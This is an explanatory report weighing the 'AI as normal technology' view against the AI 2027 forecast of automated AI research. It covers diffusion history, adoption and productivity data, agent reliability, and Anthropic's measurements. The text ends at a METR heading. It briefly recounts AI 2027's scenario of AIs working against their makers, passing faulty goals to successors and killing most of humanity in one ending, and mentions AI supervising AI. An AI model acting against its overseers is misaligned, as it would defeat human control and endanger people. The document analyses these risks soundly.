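# "AI as Normal Technology" and the Case Against Prioritizing Automated AI Research

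## The two views and the argument between them

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence will change the world deeply but over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did, and that people and institutions will set the pace more than laboratories will. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the view in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 14 April 2025. Eleven days earlier, the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, had published *AI 2027*, a very different scenario written as a story. In it, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, build better versions of themselves, and within about a year go from automating programming to far surpassing every human at every mental task.

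The disagreement matters in practice because money, research time and political attention for AI safety are limited. Many people in the field want to devote them first to automated AI research, meaning AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus them on how hospitals, companies and governments deploy AI.

### What *AI 2027* predicts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Thomas Larsen worked on it full time with him, Romeo Dean handled computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they took it on because many people talked about AI taking over but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like.

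The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that trains its models mainly to speed up its own research. The story measures this speed-up with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, but leaves out growth in computing power, which the story treats as the source of the other half of AI progress.

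The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 OpenBrain gets a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs enough copies to match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. But the multiplier rises only to 4, because extra programming labor brings diminishing returns and the AIs still lack good judgement about which experiments to run. They develop that judgement over the following months, and by December OpenBrain has superintelligence.

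The plot splits on the way there. A Chinese rival is only months behind, and a committee of company and government officials has seen signs that the AIs are working against their makers. In one ending, the committee votes to race on, the AIs come to run nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost all of humanity. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and, with a fair amount of luck, keeps control.

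The authors were less certain of the date than the title suggests. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Lifland's was 2030 for the superhuman coder alone. Kokotajlo later pushed his median for expert-level AI to about 2030. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

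In the summer of 2026 the group graded its own forecast in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It estimates that real progress has run at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and concedes that it missed on public interest in AI and on a Chinese government drive to merge the country's AI projects. That is a respectable score, but it covers the easier part of the forecast. The group wrote at the outset that its predictions through 2026 mostly extend existing trends, and that events become much harder to predict in 2027, when AI-driven research starts to change those trends. The claim that divides the group from Narayanan and Kapoor is about that later period, so nobody can grade it yet.

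### The terms of the dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for the runaway growth in machine ability that might follow. According to the intelligence-explosion view, AI will soon automate AI research, and the resulting loop will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability. The loop does not guarantee an explosion, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

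People also use "recursive self-improvement" for very different achievements. Narayanan described the range in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026. At the modest end, a model proposes small changes to its own design and a program keeps those that work, which he regards as an old technique under a new name. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. A company could announce the first and leave the public believing it had achieved the second.

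Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in less than a year. On AXRP, Lifland gave his own median as two years from automated coder to superintelligence. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or longer.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project defines "far" as a gap between the AI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median human. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the idea is coherent. They argue that intelligence does not lie on a single scale, and that what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's environment, which humans have always extended with tools. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI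 acting alone with people who use AI, and expect AI alone to be far better at only a few real-world tasks.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in mid-2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group points out that size, like intelligence, has no single scale. People can disagree about whether a long thin snake is bigger than a man, but a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than both. This refutes the objection that superintelligence is meaningless. Whether people equipped with AI could keep up with a superintelligence is a separate, empirical question.

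### Why many safety planners put automated AI research first

Their case has three steps, beginning with the expectation that AI can soon do the research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of reaching recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent. Clark writes in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that an AI smart enough to develop its own successor may come soon. People like Clark have inside knowledge of these systems, but they also have a stake in how powerful others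 believe the systems are.

The second step is that the loop accelerates, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The laboratories don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. They face little regulation, know how to use the technology, and already use their newest models in their own research. On this account, the obstacles that slow AI down in hospitals and courts don't slow it down in the laboratories. The AI Futures Project expected in 2025 that a self-improvement loop would begin within two to ten years.

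Faster AI progress would also leave less time for safety work. Researchers want to test each system before they rely on it to help build the next, and if a new generation arrives every few months, the tests have to fit into those months. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what one model does in a day, so OpenBrain uses an older AI to supervise the newer one. An AI that trains its successor can also pass on its own faulty goals. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems matters much more if those systems can fully build their successors.

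Lifland also finds slow takeoffs plausible, but they feel less pressing to him because people can still do something about them later. By this reasoning, a fast takeoff can be worth preparing for even if it isn't likely, because nobody will have time to improvise once it starts. But preparing for a takeoff that never comes takes attention from slower problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that some preparations, such as restricting who may build powerful AI, would make those problems worse.

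### What "normal" means

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor describe present-day AI as a tool, predict that it will remain a tool people can control for the foreseeable future, and prescribe treating it as one. They are predicting what they consider the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. They expect progress to continue beyond the world they describe, but they think trying to predict what comes after it is as futile as trying to predict computers would have been at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

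A technology can be "normal" in the essay's sense and still have very large effects. The essay's second sentence puts AI alongside electricity and the internet, and in his keynote Narayanan compared AI's scale to that of the Industrial Revolution. Thompson lists what has been normal for such technologies: speculative bubbles, monopolies that governments had to rein in, lost jobs, and a dangerous early period before regulation caught up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining.

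The word "normal" also doesn't imply that AI progress will stall. Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had just renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, published a guide there telling new supporters that they might have misunderstood the thesis. It holds that AI's impacts will be slow because adoption is slow, so neither a weak product release nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against it.

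This makes the normal technology view robust but hard to test. Evidence on adoption can settle it, as could an AI that visibly broke through the barriers to adoption, but news from the laboratories cannot. The view is also partly prescriptive, which makes it even harder to test, since a bad outcome might only show that society ignored the advice. The *AI 2027* team has pressed for a concrete picture of 2035 or 2045 and considers its absence a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's assumptions, because human and political choices can still lead to radically different futures.

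### The argument in five premises

The case against putting automated AI research first comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. **Diffusion takes decades.** Diffusion is the social process by which use of a technology spreads and deepens, including changes to work, organizations and law. Electricity barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners rearranged their buildings and their workforce around it.
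2. **Automating AI research is likely to be gradual.** AI developers already rely heavily on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its role to keep growing, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives.
3. **Even if it were fast, external bottlenecks would remain.** An external bottleneck is a limit on what AI can achieve that lies outside the system. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs clinical trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years.
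4. **Benefits and harms arise mainly at deployment.** A model sitting in a laboratory changes little. Someone has to build it into a product and put it to work, which gives companies, regulators and users many chances to intervene.
5. **Under deep uncertainty, policies that help in either future should come first.** Narayanan and Kapoor see no sound way to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They would start with measures that pay off whoever turns out to be right, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

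"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that effort should go into the adoption stage. This means steering how people use AI and building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit harm.

### Which premises carry the weight

Narayanan and Kapoor could give up the premise that research automation will be gradual (premise 2) without changing their conclusion, so it is not a crux for them. They write in the essay that their argument applies even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". The reason they give in their AI as Normal Technology guide is that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine, so they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

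The AI Futures Project considers this the key point of disagreement, and its members complain that the essay treats it as a side issue. They accept the word "gradual", since they expect a very steep curve rather than a sudden jump, but they point out that the face of Mount Everest is also continuous and still not safe to ski down. Their main concern is the result, a superintelligent system that could help its makers get past the obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In their view, a fast loop would remove the external bottlenecks over time, so diffusion would no longer be slow.

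So the conclusion depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, the claims about bottlenecks and deployment. If very capable AI could find ways around trials, regulation and missing data, the history of electricity would be a poor guide, because electricity could not help plan its own adoption. And if serious harm can begin inside a laboratory, before anyone releases a product, slow adoption elsewhere does not prevent that harm.

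The fifth premise, about policy under uncertainty, depends less on the others, so someone who doubts them all could still accept it and favor whistleblower protection. But it does not justify making automated AI research a lower priority, because closer monitoring of the laboratories might also help in either future. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that some measures they favor, including the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so their case for those measures still depends on the claims about bottlenecks and deployment.

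Readers can also accept half of the position. Narayanan and Kapoor note in the guide that their economic and safety arguments overlap little. The economic argument depends on barriers to diffusion, while the safety argument depends on a further claim, that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment (the problem of making an AI's aims match those of its makers). They think such control is not particularly hard to achieve. Agreeing with them about slow adoption doesn't give a business executive a reason to agree with them about control.

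Narayanan qualified the framework slightly in his keynote, saying that it is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and naming recursive self-improvement as a possible source of one. He also argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are four separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies another. If he is right, a self-improving system in a laboratory would not refute the original argument. If such a system did bring about the other three, the framework would stop applying by Narayanan's own condition.

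## How fast AI spreads through firms and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor base their first premise, that diffusion takes decades, on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. Economists often describe that history in three steps: someone invents a method, others turn it into products, and people and organizations gradually adopt them. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor split the last step in two, because people learn to use a tool much faster than they can rebuild an organization around it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each of the four stages, a way to measure it and what limits its speed.

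| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals doing realistic work | The last steps from model to product; unreliable results |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
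| Adaptation | Software made to order for each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

### Where each stage slows down

Herding limits progress in the methods stage. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades because other ideas were more popular. This limit matters least to the argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits on later stages to hold however fast methods improve.

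Turning a model into a product takes work that a better model doesn't remove. Social media companies, for example, run their recommendation systems on increasingly general models but still need on the order of a million lines of other code around them. Learning from experience can also be slow. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Scott Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He thinks the delay only reflects how much data present-day AI needs, which could fall.

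Early adopters have to learn what a tool is good for and, in risky fields, whether it is safe. Epic, a hospital software company, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of it still uses simple, decades-old statistical methods.

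Adaptation is the slowest stage. In his July 2026 keynote, which he published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that it takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility when it breaks. On that estimate, an AI that did all the coding instantly would make an engineer only one and a half times as productive, unless the company also changed the other two thirds of the job.

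### What happened when factories electrified

The electrification of factories is the main historical case for slow adaptation. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. According to the History News Network, owners built their factories on many floors around this engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

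Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This gained them little, because the building, the layout and the flow of work stayed the same. Some later added motors that each drove a group of machines through the old shafting, which meant paying for new equipment while the old equipment stood idle. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who said the change took so long because owners had steam- and water-powered plants that still worked and were unprofitable to replace.

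The large gains from electricity came when each machine got its own motor, which became common in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Owners no longer had to place machines around a shaft, so they could lay out the whole factory as a production line. They also had to hire and train differently, since workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that electricity cut the energy needed to drive machinery, but that getting more output from the same labor and capital mattered more.

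Part of this delay came from the cost of replacing working factories, which has no close parallel in AI because an office can subscribe to a chatbot without tearing down a building. The time it took to discover a better way of organizing work is more relevant. Computers are a useful check, because they didn't require new factories either. David compared computerization with electrification in *Computer and Dynamo* around 1990, when economists were puzzled that rapid innovation in computing had brought such disappointing productivity growth. He later defended the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* against critics who thought the two had little in common.

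History gives good reason to expect a long delay between a new technology and its full benefits, but much less reason to expect that delay to be 40 years.

### The gap between capability and reliability

A system that can do a task may not do it every time. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this gap a major barrier to useful AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured it at Princeton in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Narayanan, a co-author, presented the results in his keynote.

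The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, issuing refunds and changing bookings. The team used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the agent's tools fail at random.

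They scored four dimensions of reliability. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with small changes and faults. Predictability is how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Safety depends on how often it breaks rules and how much harm those violations cause.

The consistency score measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, which ordinary accuracy figures leave out. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents are both 70 percent accurate. One always succeeds at 70 percent of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so it scores 1, and a company can safely give it the tasks it can do. The other has a 70 percent chance of success at every task, so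 it scores 0.16, and nobody can tell in advance when it will fail.

Accuracy rose sharply over roughly 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the open-ended assistant tasks. Agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models judged their own confidence better and broke fewer rules. Their most common violation in customer service was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund.

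These results are less damning than the headline comparison suggests. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so a weak model's consistency score can fall as the model improves. Many models already had near-perfect scores for coping with faults and changed formats, which left little room for the average to rise. An agent with a 99 percent chance of success at every task would score 0.96 for consistency, so the consistency gap should close as accuracy approaches 100 percent. The team also used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came before OpenAI's GPT-6.

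Still, the measurements help explain why companies use AI more readily as an assistant than as a replacement. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be very useful if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, handling high-stakes work, and running without supervision.

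### How many people use AI, and how much

The spread of AI can be measured by its reach, which is how many people or firms use it at all, and by its intensity, which is how much of their work they use it for. A widely reported study found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that most of them used it infrequently, so it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The corresponding gain in labor productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points.

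The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have tracked both since then with a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The first two rows below come from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and the others from the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
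| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The 2024 figure for work hours is above the range in the essay, so comparing the two columns with each other is safer than comparing either with the essay. Every row grew by more than a third, but most of the growth in hours came from new users. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, AI saved each weekly user about 5.7 percent of their working time in 2024 and 5.6 percent in 2026. That is a little over two hours of a 40-hour week in both years, even though the models improved greatly in between.

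Two things may hide a real increase in time savings. People who start using AI later may use it less, which would lower the average. The survey also asks how many extra hours people would have needed without AI, and its highest option is "more than 4", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. A programmer whose AI does a week's work in an afternoon therefore gives the same answer as someone who saves five hours.

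Equitable Growth describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, as one would expect if learning takes time, so use should deepen even if the models stop improving.

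Gallup found a similar pattern among US employees in August 2026. Fifty-three percent used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32 percent used it at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily. Daily use was up from 13 percent in February, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

Figures for businesses depend even more on the question asked. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 about 10 percent did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). When the Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, the figure rose to about 18 percent. It reached 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees it was 40.7 percent, according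 to a calculation from the Bureau's data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026).

Other estimates are more than twice the Census figure. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its data cover only customers of Ramp, a company that provides payment cards to businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

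### Effects on output and productivity

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. If firms had already reorganized around AI, their executives should have noticed a difference. But the surveyed executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

Layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effects. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI, compared with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centers. Narayanan said in his keynote that in every case he and his colleagues examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI.

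The most careful estimate of AI's effect on US GDP mainly covers data center construction and rising share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how large GDP would be without the data center boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About a percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to American output, so the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the effect was about 0.6 percent.

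These figures measure what people spend because of AI and leave out any gain from using it, so they can't show whether AI has made workers more productive. Furman believes it has begun to, but calls the signs "debatable and not large."

Some economists see a larger effect on productivity. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms had started to benefit from their earlier investments in AI. This would fit a "J-curve", in which productivity dips while firms spend time and money reorganizing, then climbs.

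The evidence for such a takeoff is weak so far. Labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that productivity grew by 0.07 percent on a measure that counts capital as well as labor and excludes gains from working existing staff and machines harder. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects, with most of the transition yet to come.

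### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, sign a contract worth millions, connect the software to its systems and train its staff, but a doctor who wants advice from a chatbot can just type in a question. In Alexander's view, this lets AI bypass institutions, so the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, determine how fast it spreads.

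Writing in mid-2025, Alexander cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week. Alexander, a doctor, says that he and a growing number of colleagues show treatment plans to a chatbot to check for anything they missed. He also points to the tariffs that the US government announced in April 2025, which made little economic sense but matched what four popular AI models recommended when people asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI.

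Companies can be reckless too. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people went on using it to check facts.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide in AI as Normal Technology that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but the model diffuses only as they put it to use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI seems to spread so fast because everyone gets each new feature at once and has to decide whether to use it. In the early days of the internet, people could put off that decision for years, until they could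 afford a computer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think most uses of AI in risky professions are mundane. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. About 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a more serious use but a sensible one, because even an unreliable AI can help catch mistakes. Doctors who leave the decision to a machine still face malpractice suits and professional rules.

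The task data from Equitable Growth support each side in part. They support Alexander where workers can choose their own methods. About 71 percent of special education teachers and 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, roughly twice what researchers had predicted from the content of their jobs. Where privacy rules apply or mistakes have serious consequences, use falls well short of the predictions. Only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, against a predicted 61 percent, and doctors use it less than predicted for prescribing treatments. Institutions can evidently still limit AI use when they control the records or are liable for mistakes.

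These surveys don't measure how often a chatbot's answer changes a doctor's decision. The uses Alexander describes are as harmless as Narayanan and Kapoor believe if such changes are rare, but if they are common, AI already has a large influence on medicine that no hospital approved.

### What the figures can settle

The figures show that AI has a very wide reach, that most people who use it at work do so for a small part of their job, and that its effect on national productivity was small through mid-2026. Its reach has also grown unusually fast. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But a computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that personal computers might come out ahead if adoption were measured by hours of use.

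It is still unclear whether adaptation will take decades. From late 2024 to mid-2026, the share of work hours in which Americans used AI rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year, or about 28 percent a year in relative terms. The share would reach half of all work hours in about 35 years if it kept rising by the same number of points, but in a little over eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Less than two years of data is too little to distinguish linear from exponential growth. Even if people used AI in half of all work hours, firms might not have reorganized, since people can use AI to do the same tasks in the same way.

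National averages are also a poor test of Alexander's position, because his argument concerns AI companies, governments and armed forces. Productivity across the economy depends on the typical firm, so its slow adaptation is good evidence that economic change will be gradual. It is much weaker evidence about shifts in power or about danger, because a few bold users may be enough to cause either. For example, an official who sets a tariff after one conversation with a chatbot adds only minutes to the hours of use measured in surveys.

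## How much of AI research AI already does

Slow adoption across the economy might not delay an intelligence explosion at all, because very few organizations would have to adopt AI for one to happen. For example, a hospital that refuses to buy an AI tool doesn't slow down the company that built it. The AI Futures Project focuses on AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies matter most, because their use of AI in research would drive the explosion.

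An AI company can skip much of what delays other adopters. It has expertise, faces little regulation, and can use a model before release without negotiating a contract or trusting an outside supplier. If the model makes a mistake, the result is usually just a failed experiment. AI companies are also eager to use AI in their research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the chance to speed up AI research may be the most significant thing about advanced AI. Armed forces may adopt AI almost as quickly. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

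Given this objection, national adoption figures alone can't show that takeoff will be slow. But AI companies also have to reorganize their work around a new tool. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and that its staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Measurements are therefore needed to tell how much AI speeds up research inside these companies, and Anthropic has published some of its own.

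### What Anthropic's figures show

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. (The article's introduction uses 2021–2025 as the baseline. This report uses 2024 because output per engineer was flat until then and began to climb in 2025.) Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

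Anthropic concedes that its eightfold figure, which counts lines of code, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. Engineers also now do work that they would once have skipped, such as building exploratory tools or clearing up old problems. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes surely helped the company, but they did not bring its next model four years closer.

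In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, had already criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their output.

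Some of Anthropic's tests come closer to research. In one, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world speedup, because the number depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The company also sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so the test mainly measures how well Claude can carry out an experiment.

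Another experiment left more to the AI. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

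The evidence on judgement is thinner. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI's choice or the researcher's was better. It preferred the choice of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time and that of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. Such an assistant is useful to a researcher who can tell good advice from bad, but it can't yet replace the researcher.

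### Deciding, executing and delivering

Engineers can write far more code without making much more progress if coding is not the main part of their job. In his keynote in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging, which he calls "execution", make up about a third of software work. He divides the rest into deciding what to build and delivering the software, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it.

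Suppose a project takes 30 hours, 10 of them for execution. If AI makes execution ten times faster, those 10 hours shrink to 1 and the project takes 21 hours, a speedup of 30/21, or about 1.43. If execution took no time, the other 20 hours would remain and the speedup would be 1.5. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). This can't exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes.

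The result changes quickly once AI also speeds up deciding and delivering.

| Execution | Deciding and delivering | Hours for the project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | Unchanged | 21 | 1.43 |
| Instant | Unchanged | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 times as fast | Twice as fast | 11 | 2.7 |
| 10 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 5 | 6 |
| 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 3 | 10 |

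Narayanan says that AI is not shrinking these other two thirds and that they are arguably growing. If they grew from 20 hours to 25, tenfold faster execution would make the engineer only 1.15 times as fast. Anthropic's experience partly supports him, because human review of code has become a bottleneck there. But review is part of delivery, and AI has begun to do some of it. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures.

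Anthropic's code figure is also hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 1.5. If each project needed as much code as before, engineers who finished 1.5 times as many projects would write 1.5 times as much code, but Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much. Either each project now involves more than five times as much code, a lot of which may be worth little, or AI has sped up far more than a third of the work. A count of lines can't show which is true.

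The share of the work left to people may also be different in AI research. Anthropic describes setting the direction as a "single-digit fraction" of the work and thinks Claude could handle the rest. If people kept only 5 percent of the work, research could become at most 20 times faster. Narayanan and Anthropic can therefore agree on Amdahl's law and still expect very different speedups, because he leaves two thirds of the work to people and Anthropic leaves less than a tenth. Both shares are rough estimates, and the only way to avoid relying on them is to measure the speed of research directly.

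### METR's measurements, from 2025 to 2026

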